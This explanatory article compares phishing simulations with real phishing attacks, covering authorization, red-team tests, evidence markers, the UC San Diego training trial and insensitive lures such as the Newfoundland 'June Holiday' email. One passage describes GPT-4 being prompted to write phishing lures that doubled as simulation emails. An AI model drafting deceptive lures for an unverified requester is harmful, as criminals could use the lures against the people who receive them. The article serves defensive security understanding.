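# Phishing simulations and how to tell them from phishing attacks

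## What a phishing simulation is and why the message alone does not identify its sender

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into opening harmful software. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguishes mass campaigns, sent to millions of inboxes, from spear phishing, where the attacker uses facts about a company or its staff to make the message more persuasive. Much phishing relies on brand impersonation, in which the sender copies a real organization's name, logo, layout or style so that the email seems to come from a bank or software firm the recipient already deals with. The message is called the lure, and its link often leads to a lookalike domain, a web address chosen to resemble a real one.

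A phishing simulation is an imitation phishing message sent to an organization's own people with the organization's permission. Employers use simulations to measure how many staff fall for a lure and to teach the ones who do. According to Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, some employers mainly want something to show an auditor. Whether the teaching works is disputed, but the practice is common. Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* draws on 13.9 million simulated messages.

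A phishing simulation has to resemble a real attack to be useful, so it can be hard to tell which one an email is. Both scammers and government agencies have sent deceptive emails about the Thrift Savings Plan (TSP), the retirement plan for US federal employees. In 2006, a scam email sent plan members to a lookalike site that asked for their Social Security numbers and plan PINs (Government Executive, *TSP officials say few plan members fell for ‘phishing’ scam*, 2006). The Justice Department tested its own staff with an email signed "Thrift Savings Plan Account Coordinator" that directed them to enter their IDs and passwords on an outside website (ABA Journal, *Justice Department Hoaxes Employees in Security Test*). In February 2014, the US Army sent an email from accountservices@tspgov.us that urged people to verify changes to their accounts at www.tspgov.us (Nextgov, *It Took Feds 13 Days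 to Unravel a TSP Cyber Hoax*, 2014).

All three emails use the same brand and make much the same request. Bad grammar made some people suspicious of the 2006 scam, but grammar does not identify the sender, because a careful criminal fixes mistakes and a tester may leave them in on purpose.

### One campaign, step by step

NHS England and the University of Texas at San Antonio both have well-documented phishing simulation programs. NHS England offers its program to health service organizations. The university runs simulations every month, and Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues used its program to send lures to 9,129 employees for *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024).

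A phishing simulation needs approval before it begins. According to NHS England's *Simulated phishing training tool*, the NHS request form records that the organization has the right level of authorization. At the Texas university, a committee of more than eight people from legal affairs, human resources and other offices reviews and approves the email templates. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a European company of more than 30,000 employees that took well over a year to choose a provider, at a cost of at least €50,000 in staff time. Where outside testers do the work, a scope document sets out what they may do. A criminal campaign has no equivalent of these steps, but the email does not have to show whether they took place.

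The sender then draws up a target list. An NHS campaign can cover up to 30,000 addresses. NPSA's *Don't Take the Bait* (2017), advice from the UK's protective security agency, suggests grouping staff by length of service, seniority, location or department. Criminals build their lists from company websites and social media, or from the contacts of an account they have already hijacked. Both employers and criminals may single out new recruits. Employers want to find out whether new recruits are easier to fool. Criminals suspect they are because, as one professional tester told IT Brew in *Challenge accepted*, they have nothing to compare a strange email with.

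Testers usually pick the brand and template from a catalogue. Microsoft's simulation product includes ready-made imitations of the GitHub, LinkedIn and Microsoft login pages, according to Microsoft's *Login pages in Attack simulation training*. The catalogue of Bob's Business, a simulation vendor, lists lures about sign-ins to HubSpot and Slack, with the sender domains accounts-hubspot.co.uk and slackchannels.co.uk. Criminals can similarly buy templates, hosting and kits that defeat multi-factor authentication from "phishing-as-a-service" platforms. Both testers and criminals use some tools, including Gophish. The Texas team modelled its lures on attacks the university had suffered, including the fake job offer, the most common kind there.

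Simulations and attacks are sent differently, but the recipient can't see the difference. A criminal has to get past the mail filter, while a tester arranges for the filter to let the message through. The NHS service runs tests beforehand to check that it will. The Texas simulations bypassed the filters and appeared to come from internal addresses. Real attackers had done the same earlier, when they took over seven of the university's accounts and created inbox rules to hide their activity, aiming to divert payments to an overseas account.

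The link opens a landing page, typically a copied login form. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) warned its staff about a criminal campaign in which emails that seemed to come from an NHS address led to an imitation Microsoft 365 page that harvested passwords. The NHS's own simulations record that someone submitted credentials but capture no data, according to NHS England's *NHS simulated phishing tool user journey*. The forms used in an attack and a simulation could look identical and differ only in what the server does after someone enters a password.

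The training page is usually the first difference a victim can see between a simulation and an attack. At the Texas university, anyone who entered a password immediately saw a page beginning "Oops! You clicked on a simulated phishing test!" A criminal would prefer that the victim notice nothing. But Volkamer and colleagues describe simulations that instead redirect the victim to a legitimate website or blame a fault in the email service, and tell staff the truth later or never.

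Criminals can also fake the notice that tells staff an earlier email was a simulation. Volkamer and colleagues warn that an attacker can pose as the campaign's organizer and email staff a link to their "results". The genuine notice from NHS England would make a decent template because it tells people they fell prey to an internal phishing campaign, sets a deadline and comes with a calendar attachment.

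After a simulation, the tester reports who opened the message, who clicked, who entered information and who alerted security, whereas a criminal ends up with working passwords. The university gives its leadership only aggregate figures and a risk score.

### When almost nobody knows

In the routine awareness campaigns described above, staff know in general that tests happen. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees of one company who each received eight simulated emails over about 15 months. They were unaware of the study but knew the company might occasionally send phishing exercises. Even so, the company cancelled one planned lure, an imitation of a fraudulent request from the chief executive, after it caused confusion.

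Red-team phishing is more secretive. A red team attacks an organization as a real adversary would, within agreed limits, and a phishing email may be only the first step. TIBER-EU is the European framework for such tests in finance. The European Central Bank (ECB) explains in *What is TIBER-EU?* that only a small "control team" inside the target knows about the test. In its *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the ECB advises keeping that team as small as possible and warns that the authorities may refuse to certify a test if the defenders find out. The ECB expects defenders who spot the intrusion to treat it as real. If they file a police report, the head of the control team should pause the test and disclose as little as possible.

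A training page would spoil a red-team test, since the first person to click would learn of the test and could tell the defenders. A red-team lure may therefore lead to a login form that collects the password, with no explanation for weeks. The ECB allows 14 to 15 weeks for the attack phase alone. Anyone who has learned to recognize simulations by their training pages will mistake this one for a real attack.

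### Who has to judge, and from what

The recipient has the message, the sender's address, the link and some knowledge of their own circumstances. That knowledge can mislead them. Of the 463 people who entered data in the Texas experiment, 34 answered a questionnaire, and some of them had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, just before a lure on that subject arrived. Respondents also relied heavily on the internal sender address, which would not have protected them from a message sent through a hijacked account.

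A mail filter uses technical evidence: IP addresses, domain names, lists of permitted and blocked senders, and attachment types. It doesn't check contracts or committee minutes that would show a simulation was authorized, so somebody has to configure an exception. Web browsers have the same limitation. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ* says that Google's Safe Browsing service blocks some of Microsoft's own simulation links as deceptive. Classifying them that way is reasonable based on the page alone.

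The owner of an imitated brand tends to learn of a simulation late, and from its customers. The Army's emails went out on 11 February 2014, and plan members began alerting TSP three days later. On the 20th TSP traced the website to an Army command and contacted the Army, which confirmed the exercise on the 24th. The Army address alone could not show that the emails were an exercise, because intruders can run fake pages from hijacked servers. TribLive's *Army pleased its fake phishing got no bites* reported that even the Pentagon's own Chief Information Office did not know the email had come from inside the military.

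A domain registrar, which sells the web address, has the name and whatever details the buyer supplied. A hosting company can also inspect the page and the customer's account, but even that may not be enough to tell a test from an attack. In August 2018 the security firm Lookout and the host DigitalOcean alerted the Democratic National Committee (DNC) to a copy of the login page for VoteBuilder, the party's voter database. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that the group examining the page agreed it was a nearly complete phishing attempt, DigitalOcean suspended the account, and the DNC called in federal law enforcement. It turned out that a contractor hired by Michigan Democrats to test security had built the page.

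An AI model asked to draft the lure may have the least evidence of whether it is for a simulation or an attack. Bethany and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write half of their emails. One prompt asked for a supervisor's email telling a direct report to "click some link with some urgency to enter some information about professional development". None of the three prompts mentioned a test, the university or the committee, or used the word "phishing", so a criminal could have written the same prompts. GPT-4's emails had a 12% click rate, compared with 11% for those of a communications professional. The requester can add that the work is authorized, but a criminal could also claim this.

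### Markers and odds

All these judges need a marker, meaning any feature of a message, page, tool or request that someone offers as evidence of an authorized simulation. A marker is forgeable if an attacker can produce it as easily as a tester can. For example, the simulation vendor KnowBe4 by default adds the text "X-PHISHTEST" to its emails' headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. This marker is forgeable because a criminal can add the same text.

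A verifiable marker is one that the judge can check with a party the attacker does not control. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for the Red Team Test Plan* (2020), the testers give the control team (then called the white team) a list of the domains, emails and infrastructure they will use, before the test starts. A criminal cannot add a domain to that list, so the team can use it to tell the test from a real attack that arrives at the same time.

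The likelihood ratio is how often a marker appears in simulations divided by how often it appears in attacks. The judge multiplies the initial odds that a message is a simulation by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's staff report 500 suspicious emails, of which 400 are simulations and 100 are attacks. The starting odds that a reported email is a simulation are then 4 to 1. A forgeable marker appears in 90% of the simulations and 60% of the attacks. A verifiable marker appears in 60% of the simulations and, because of mistakes and leaks, 1% of the attacks.

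| What the judge finds | Simulations | Attacks | Likelihood ratio | Odds for simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked yet | 400 | 100 | none | 4 to 1 |
| Forgeable marker present | 360 | 60 | 1.5 | 6 to 1 |
| Verifiable marker present | 240 | 1 | 60 | 240 to 1 |
| Verifiable marker absent | 160 | 99 | about 0.4 | about 1.6 to 1 |

The forgeable marker appears in more of the simulations, but it is much weaker evidence because it also appears in most of the attacks. It would get weaker with use. If criminals noticed it and copied it into 90% of their emails, the ratio would fall to 1 and the marker would no longer help the judge tell simulations from attacks.

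The starting odds also matter, and 4 to 1 in favor of a simulation may be too high. Three exercises the size of the Texas one would produce about 27,000 simulated emails in three months. Over 90 days, the same university removed 40,944 real phishing emails that had got past its first defenses. These figures put the starting odds of a simulation at roughly 2 to 3. From there, the invented forgeable marker would raise the odds only to even, while the verifiable one would still raise them to 40 to 1.

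When the verifiable marker is missing, as in the last row of the table, the odds that an email is a simulation drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. Simulation is still the likelier explanation, since 160 of the 259 emails without the marker are simulations. Failing to confirm a test therefore does not prove an attack. TSP had no confirmation for 13 days, though the Army's exercise was authorized all along. It also matters whom the judge asks. In the VoteBuilder case, the DNC said neither it nor VoteBuilder had authorized the test, while the chairman of the Michigan party said his organization had approved it, according to CyberScoop's *DNC says phishing incident was a false alarm*.

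## The UC San Diego Health trial of phishing training

Employers usually justify phishing simulations as a way to teach staff to recognize real attacks. If the simulations don't teach this, copying a bank's login page or faking a notice from human resources (HR) is harder to defend. The evidence is mixed enough that *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the value of simulation training "hotly-debated".

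The largest randomized trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a medical center in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed eight months of simulations there. The simulations used ten different phishing emails and involved more than 19,500 employees.

### How the trial worked

The hospital sent each employee one simulated phishing email on roughly one day a month between January and October 2023. An employee failed by clicking the link. The trial did not test whether people would then enter a password, so the failures include anyone who would have backed out after seeing a fake login form.

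At the start, the hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 people each. When people in the control group clicked a simulated phishing link, they saw only a "404" error, which normally means a web page doesn't exist. People in the other four groups saw a training page based on material from Proofpoint, the company whose platform the hospital used. One group got a static page of tips, such as hovering over links before clicking. Another got an interactive exercise with questions about a sample phishing email. The last two groups got versions of the static page and the exercise built around the email they had just fallen for.

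Employees in the control group who clicked in an authorized simulation found what looked like a dead link. In two of the months, someone misconfigured the mail filter's exceptions for part of this group, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of the simulation emails sent to those employees.

All ten lures came from Proofpoint's template library. The order varied between employees, and every lure went to people in all five groups.

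| Lure | Supposed sender | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account suspended | IT security team | 1.82% |
| Password stolen by hackers | IT support | 1.85% |
| Open enrollment for benefits | HR | 7.62% |
| Document shared through Microsoft OneDrive | An unfamiliar person | 8.99% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | An unfamiliar doctor | 9.20% |
| DocuSign document to review | Someone at a financial-sounding domain | 9.63% |
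| New building evacuation plan | HR | 10.33% |
| Speeding ticket | Traffic enforcement | 18.60% |
| New dress code | HR | 27.65% |
| New vacation and sick-time policy | HR | 30.80% |

The vacation email's click rate was about 17 times that of the Outlook email. If an employer sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, its failure rate would fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything, and without a control group it might credit the training for the drop.

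### What the training changed

Hospital staff also have to take a yearly online security course made by KnowBe4. They take it at different times of year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished it with people who had finished it many months earlier. The two groups failed at about the same rate. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of failing by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), which was not a statistically significant change. This doesn't quite prove that the course is useless, because everyone had to take it, and without an untrained group for comparison, a benefit that never faded would not show up.

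The training pages helped a little. Averaged over the ten lures, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found that the trained groups' odds of failing were 9.5% lower than the control group's.

UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes this as a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking. The 2% is the difference in percentage points, rounded up. A reader who takes it as a relative reduction will think the effect was about a fifth of its real size.

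Still, the training had only a small effect. On the vacation email, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups. The training pages worked much better on the stolen-password email, cutting the failure rate from 3.4% to about 1%, but few people fell for that email even without training.

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month. One person clicked every time. Hundreds of people avoided seven simulations and then failed the eighth. This is a problem for any training given only to people who click, because a typical simulation fooled only about 10% of staff, and the other 90% got no lesson that month.

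### Who read the training page

Most people who did get a lesson ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of those. Only 24% of sessions ended with the person clicking the button to confirm that they had finished. The rate was similar for first sessions (23%) and later ones (24%), so fatigue from repeated training doesn't alone explain why so few people finished.

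This may be why laboratory studies tend to get better results. Ho and colleagues mention one in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training. Those volunteers had set aside the time, unlike an employee who clicks on a fake DocuSign email between two meetings. The British research center CREST also found training benefits in a lab experiment, along with signs that some kinds of simulation harm people's wellbeing.

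Among people assigned to interactive training, the few who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of failing later simulations than those who had completed none. This is the trial's most hopeful result, but it doesn't show that requiring everyone to finish would help. Although the hospital randomly assigned the training pages, employees chose whether to complete them. Those who stop work to answer every question about a phishing email may already be more careful with email.

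Ho and colleagues have an argument against this explanation. If careful people finish training, those who finish the static page should do better too, and they didn't. But the two kinds of training took different amounts of effort to finish, which weakens the argument. To finish the static page, an employee only had to scroll down and click a button. The interactive exercise required an answer to every question, and people completed the generic version about half as often (15.6% of sessions, compared with 32.6%). So finishing the exercise might pick out unusually careful people even if finishing the static page does not. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

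### Other field studies

In *Phishing in Organizations*, the training page seemed to do harm. Half of the employees in that experiment got a voluntary training page after they fell for a lure. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, a difference of a little under one percentage point per email. Some employees may have misunderstood the page. Of those who remembered seeing it, 43% said it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails.

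In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of being reminded that phishing exists. They sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some people who entered their credentials saw a training page. Others got only a warning, copied to their manager, that another failure would mean mandatory training. A control group received neither. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who got the page and 1.5% of those who got the warning. The difference between the page and the warning was not significant, so the researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder.

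Training people beforehand didn't clearly help either. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave a course to most of the 12,511 staff they studied at a financial technology firm, then sent everyone one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% for people who had taken the course and 9.8% for those who hadn't. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

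The study with the best results had no untrained group for comparison. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent over 13,000 simulated phishing emails during 2024 to more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded an attachment or submitted information had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

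The training may have caused this, but the companies also held awareness sessions, staff came and went, and the emails changed. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 36% across the 31 templates. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures, which gives some reason to think that training or experience matters.

Tóth and colleagues also say that feedback made people 70% less likely to repeat a mistake, because about 70% of those who failed did so only once. That could happen without any learning. Employees received about ten emails each, and 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If everyone had a constant 5.1% chance of failing each email, about 78% of those who failed would do so only once.

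Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied what people do after they click on a simulated phishing email. They used logs from 17 campaigns that a large research university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 faculty and staff. People who clicked on one simulation clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked.

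Much of that gap exists because some people click on more emails than others. Hydari and colleagues adjusted for these stable differences using factors such as each person's job and whether they clicked on their first simulation. They also reweighted the data because a person's past clicks and reports affect both whether they see a training page now and whether they click next time. Adjusting for stable differences alone left a 1.4-point increase in the chance of clicking on the next simulation, while combining both methods left a 7.1-point increase. They treat these figures as plausible lower and upper bounds, though the accuracy of the range depends on the adjustments.

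People seem slightly more likely to click again after clicking and seeing the training page. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a harmless click followed by a friendly page may embolden people.

This is compatible with the San Diego result because the studies made different comparisons. Everyone who clicked at the university saw a training page, so Hydari and colleagues compared clickers with people who hadn't clicked. Ho and colleagues compared people who would get a training page with people who would get an error. Clicking on a simulation could make people a bit more careless, and a training page could partly reverse that effect.

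The mandatory course is harder to reconcile with the other results. Ho and colleagues and Tóth and colleagues could both be right, because employees could close the pages in the first study but had to finish the course in the second. However, Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from enforcing training on the people who failed most often, which is a reason to doubt that compulsion explains the fall. The clearest conflict is between the San Diego trial and *Phishing in Organizations*, since both randomly assigned training pages and found effects in opposite directions, though their pages, lures and workforces all differed. Both effects were much smaller than the difference between an easy lure and a hard one.

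### Better pages, reporting and measurement

Defenders of simulations often blame the training. Ira Winkler writes on the blog of Hoxhunt, a vendor, that if a monkey makes horrible music with a violin, it isn't the violin's fault. The monkey represents both badly designed programs and the academic researcher.

McKerchar makes a more measured case in *Phake phishing*, written for the security company Sophos, which has run simulations on its own staff since 2019. He repeats the criticisms that the San Diego trial covered a single organization, counted only clicks, and ignored the design and quality of the training. The first two are correct. The third is only partly fair. The hospital did compare four designs, but they all drew on one vendor's material, and a very different course might work better.

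The university data provide some evidence about what a better page would look like. People who saw a page with none of the features that Hydari and colleagues coded were 6.2 points more likely to click next time. The increase was only 0.1 points when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and also urged people to report suspicious messages. Marking up the warning signs in the email seemed to make things slightly worse. But each campaign paired one lure with one page, and nobody randomized the pages, so it is hard to be sure the page made the difference.

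McKerchar's main reply is that simulations should teach people to report phishing. An employee who ignores a malicious email is safe, but the security team doesn't know about the attack. If someone reports it, the team can block the website and remove the email from other inboxes. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes. Over the last five months of the experiment, staff reports also revealed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

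That is a good argument for a reporting button but a weaker one for simulations, because employees can use the button without them. Rozema and Davis found that 9.7% of people who took the course reported the simulated email, compared with 8.9% of those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised later reporting by 0.8 points. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, so the San Diego trial doesn't show whether simulations increase it.

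Vendors have far larger datasets, but these cover customers who already run simulations and provide little evidence of whether the simulations help. The security vendor Fortra reports that recipients flagged 10.5% of simulated emails across more than 7,500 campaigns. A benchmark from the vendor Pistachio covers 123,692 users at 648 organizations, according to Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*.

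The vendors don't agree on what to count, either. Fortra's John Wilson told Help Net Security that the click rate matters most, since one click can be enough to install malware, and that pushing people to report could overwhelm the security team with false alarms. *Phishing in Organizations* found the workload manageable at a company where 21,000 people had the reporting button. Software sorted most of the reports, and staff had to handle about one and a half a day.

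Employers can also use simulations to measure how vulnerable they are to phishing, whether or not employees learn from the simulations. They have to account for how hard each email is to recognize as phishing. The Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates this difficulty by how many warning signs an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work. Rozema and Davis found click rates of 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. If a company reports a falling click rate without a rating like this, the rate may have fallen only because the emails got easier.

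McKerchar adds that simulations let the security team practice tracing the link, blocking the domain and removing the email from inboxes, even if employees soon forget the exercise.

### Whether the results justify the impersonation

If an employer can expect a training page to prevent about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails, teaching is a fairly weak reason to copy another company's brand. The brand's owner may have to answer confused customers and gets nothing in return. Ho and colleagues think organizations would probably get more for their money from hardware-based multi-factor authentication and from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These can protect people who have already fallen for a phishing email.

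Employers may not need to imitate outside brands to run a hard test. In San Diego, the HR emails about vacation and dress code fooled about three times as many people as the OneDrive and DocuSign emails. The HR email about evacuation fooled only slightly more people than the OneDrive and DocuSign emails, and the one about open enrollment fooled fewer. Tóth and colleagues found that emails appearing to come from inside the company were slightly more successful. There were exceptions, including their most successful email, which imitated a notification from the work-tracking software Jira. However, staff have objected strongly to some internal lures.

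If people mainly need reminding about phishing, a plain email could work as well as a fake phishing email, without the employer deceiving anyone. Lain and colleagues didn't test this, because their warnings went only to people who had already failed a simulation. Until someone tests it, an employer can reasonably argue that the deception might make the reminder more memorable.

A phishing simulation that teaches poorly is still not an attack. The San Diego control group got deceptive emails and no lesson, but the hospital had approved the emails and wasn't using them to steal from anyone. A red team's phishing email also has a legitimate purpose, even though it teaches the recipient nothing at the time.

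An educational purpose also does little to help an outsider identify a simulation. A training page can tell people who follow the link that the email was a test, which is one reason landing pages came up in Facebook's dispute with the simulation vendor Wombat, but a criminal can copy the page and a tester can leave it out. The owner of a copied brand could cite the San Diego trial when asking employers to stop using its name, but the trial would not help it work out whether a particular email came from an employer or a criminal.

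## The Newfoundland paid-leave test and other lures that staff objected to

An employer's permission makes a phishing email a simulation, but staff may still object to it. On 16 June 2026, NL Health Services, the health authority of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, sent its staff an email titled "June Holiday". It promised all employees an extra paid day off for their work on CorCare, a new system of shared patient records, and asked them to register by clicking a link. The holiday did not exist. The authority was testing whether staff would click, and those who did got a "fail" mark, according to SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test*.

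CorCare had gone live on 25 April, according to HR Reporter's *'Nothing short of cruel'*. NAPE (2026), a union that represents some of the staff, said in a statement that many staff had gone without vacation and worked extra hours to get it running.

CP24's *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* (2026) puts the number of people who received the email in the thousands, while ITPro's *'They risk damaging confidence'* puts it in the hundreds. The health authority's apology gives no figure. Thousands seems more likely, since the email promised the day off to all employees and the nurses' union alone represents more than 6,000 people.

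One clue was that the email came from remailmail.com, a domain outside the health authority. Some recipients were suspicious enough to ask NAPE whether the offer was genuine, which is how the union learned of the test that afternoon. Checking through a separate channel is sensible, although asking a union doesn't alert the security team. Others believed the email. One person who clicked told their union that they had teared up at first, thinking someone had finally noticed their hard work, and then felt foolish.

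Three unions objected publicly, though none of them opposed security training. NAPE wanted the people responsible removed from their positions. The nurses' union, RNU (2026), said the problem was the judgment behind the test, and its president, Yvette Coffey, later demanded that staff actually get the day off. Sherry Hillier, president of CUPE NL, the provincial branch of the Canadian Union of Public Employees, complained in the union's statement, *Union*, that the employer knew workers were desperate for time off and exploited that desperation.

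The interim chief executive, Ron Johnson, apparently didn't know about the test. *Unions Want Accountability After Phishing Test by NLHS* (Strickland, 2026) reports that NAPE's president had to explain to him what was happening. Johnson apologized on 17 June. In the statement from NL Health Services (2026), he called the approach "not appropriate" and said the authority was reviewing how it develops and communicates such exercises. He did not apologize for testing staff. The authority had a strong reason to test them, because in 2021 a hacker from the Hive ransomware group used a stolen password to get into the province's health systems, some of which were offline for months.

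Johnson also announced an internal investigation into how the email came to be written and sent, including whether the author was an employee or a contractor at Ernst & Young, which helps with the authority's security campaigns. He said proper checks and balances would have stopped the email, according to VOCM's *NL Health Services Apologizes for Phishing Excercise That Baited Health Care Workers* (2026). The authority promised to finish the investigation within two weeks. More than two months later, on 2 September, *NLHS Still Reviewing Controversial Holiday Phishing Exercise* (Fagan, 2026) reported that the authority still wasn't ready to share the details. By then the authority was saying that the exercise had "good intentions".

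### Four similar cases

| Employer and date | Supposed sender | Promise or threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribune Publishing, September 2020 | Human resources | A bonus of $5,000 to $10,000 | Apologized for a "misleading and insensitive" topic |
| GoDaddy, December 2020 | The company, under a "Holiday Party" banner | A $650 holiday bonus | Sent people who clicked back to training, then apologized |
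| UC Santa Cruz, August 2024 | The campus, in an emergency notification | An Ebola case on campus | Apologized the next day for causing panic |
| Madison Square Garden, September 2026 | The company | A free Knicks championship ring | Called the lure an "unfortunate mistake" and apologized to employees and fans |

The timing made both bonus emails worse. Tribune, a newspaper publisher, had cut pay and put reporters on unpaid leave that year, and its email said that cost-cutting had made the bonuses possible, according to CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus*. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, had already told staff they would get no bonus, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing*. About 500 GoDaddy employees clicked anyway. Two days later they learned they had failed a test and would have to retake a course,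 The Copper Courier reported.

The Santa Cruz email said a university employee had caught Ebola on a visit to South Africa. Alicia Riley, a sociologist there who studies infectious disease, told the news site Lookout Santa Cruz that she believed it at first. She then checked with colleagues, reported the email, and got a reply that began "Good news". She wrote back that the topic was irresponsible and that naming South Africa fed racist misinformation about outbreaks. The university's security chief, Brian Hall, accepted both points in his apology.

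Madison Square Garden (MSG) defended its test by saying that hackers had recently extorted the company using a login obtained through "a similar phishing attack", as CBS News' *MSG says phishing test offering free Knicks championship rings* reported. According to 404 Media's *How Hackers Broke into Madison Square Garden*, the hackers phoned a low-level employee and talked their way in. This makes the attack a weak justification for the ring email, because practice with suspicious emails may not help much with a phone call.

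### Realism

The main argument for these lures is that criminals use them too. Tribune said it had been a victim of such attacks and that attackers regularly promise bonuses. GoDaddy said its test mimicked real attempts, according to CBS News' *GoDaddy apologizes for "insensitive" phishing email offering bonuses to employees*. The Ebola theme is also realistic, since UCLA's *Phish Bowl*, a list of known phishing attempts on that campus, includes one titled "Important: Ebola Case Linked to Your Class".

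An employer whose tests avoid every subject that staff care about will probably underestimate how many of them a determined criminal could fool. In the San Diego hospital trial, more people fell for the notice about vacation and sick time than for any other lure.

But an employer can prepare staff for a cruel lure without sending them one. It could show them a real bonus scam and explain how it worked, although this wouldn't measure how many would have clicked. It could also test them with a milder lure on the same subject. An email announcing a new vacation policy, like the one in San Diego, can test whether people click on news about leave without offering them a reward for their sacrifices and then taking it back.

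The June Holiday email did much of its harm because the employer sent it, which is also what made it a simulation. Staff would have been angry at a criminal who sent the same email, but because it came from their employer, they took it as a sign of how little management valued them. Coffey could also ask the health authority to honor the promise, which nobody would ask of a scammer.

### Trust, reporting and genuine notices

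Opponents worry that these lures will affect how staff respond to later emails. Simon McNally of the security company Thales told ITPro that lures about pay, leave or hardship could damage trust in legitimate internal messages. In IT Brew's *Where a phishing test goes wrong*, Erich Kron of KnowBe4 said that badly timed themes can make employees resentful and less willing to report real threats.

A drop in reporting would make real attacks harder to find, because security teams rely on staff reports. However, McNally and Kron gave professional opinions and cited no measurements. Riley reported the Ebola email despite being furious about it. A security team could learn more by comparing how often staff report real phishing before and after a test that upset them.

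The worry about genuine notices is easier to support, because some of these lures closely resembled messages the employer might really send. Boston 25 News' *Knicks championship ring email used as part of simulated phishing attack* (2026) reports that MSG was planning to give out more than 275 rings and other pieces of jewelry, and said people other than players would get theirs about four to six weeks after opening night. An employee who had learned from the September test might reasonably delete a real invitation to choose a ring.

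Sarah Fiete, a marketing director, described a similar problem in Mint's *No, You Aren't Getting a Bonus. Your Company Is Just Testing You*. A previous employer sent her a phishing test that offered a gift card as thanks for her hard work. The company had given out real gift cards before, so the offer was not suspicious in itself.

An employee who ignores a real bonus email can usually sort it out later, but one who ignores a real outbreak warning could get sick or infect someone else. Hall said in the apology that the email had potentially undermined trust in public health messaging. The Ebola lure may therefore have been the most harmful of the five, even though it didn't exploit anyone's hopes. Since criminals also fake health alerts, a university should still teach people how to check one, for example on the university's official website.

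### What consent would require

Psychologists face a similar problem, because some experiments work only if the participants don't know what is being tested. The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets researchers skip informed consent in some workplace studies, as long as the study is unlikely to cause distress or harm, doesn't risk anyone's employability and keeps results confidential. Researchers may deceive participants only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people in research they can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. Afterwards they must explain the deception as early as feasible and let people withdraw their data.

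The code doesn't bind a hospital's IT department, and a routine simulation usually isn't research, but the code's standards are a useful comparison. A simulation meant to measure who clicks arguably needs deception, since people won't click on an email they know is a test. The June Holiday email is harder to justify under the standard on distress. Whether or not the distress was severe, anyone who knew how tired the staff were and how hard it was to get leave could have predicted their reaction.

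Many employers give general notice instead of asking for consent. In UC San Diego's *Campuswide Expansion of Simulated Phishing Campaigns* (2023), the security office told academics and staff that simulations would start that month. UC Santa Cruz gave similar notice four years before the Ebola email, though it had already sent one simulation to get a baseline. Its *Simulated Phishing Awareness Campaign* (2020) said to expect several simulated emails that academic year and promised that people who clicked would face no negative consequences and would not be identified.

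Notice like this makes a test less of a betrayal, but it isn't consent, because employees can't refuse. They also still don't know which email is the test, so someone who knows that the university runs simulations can still spend a Sunday morning believing that a colleague has Ebola.

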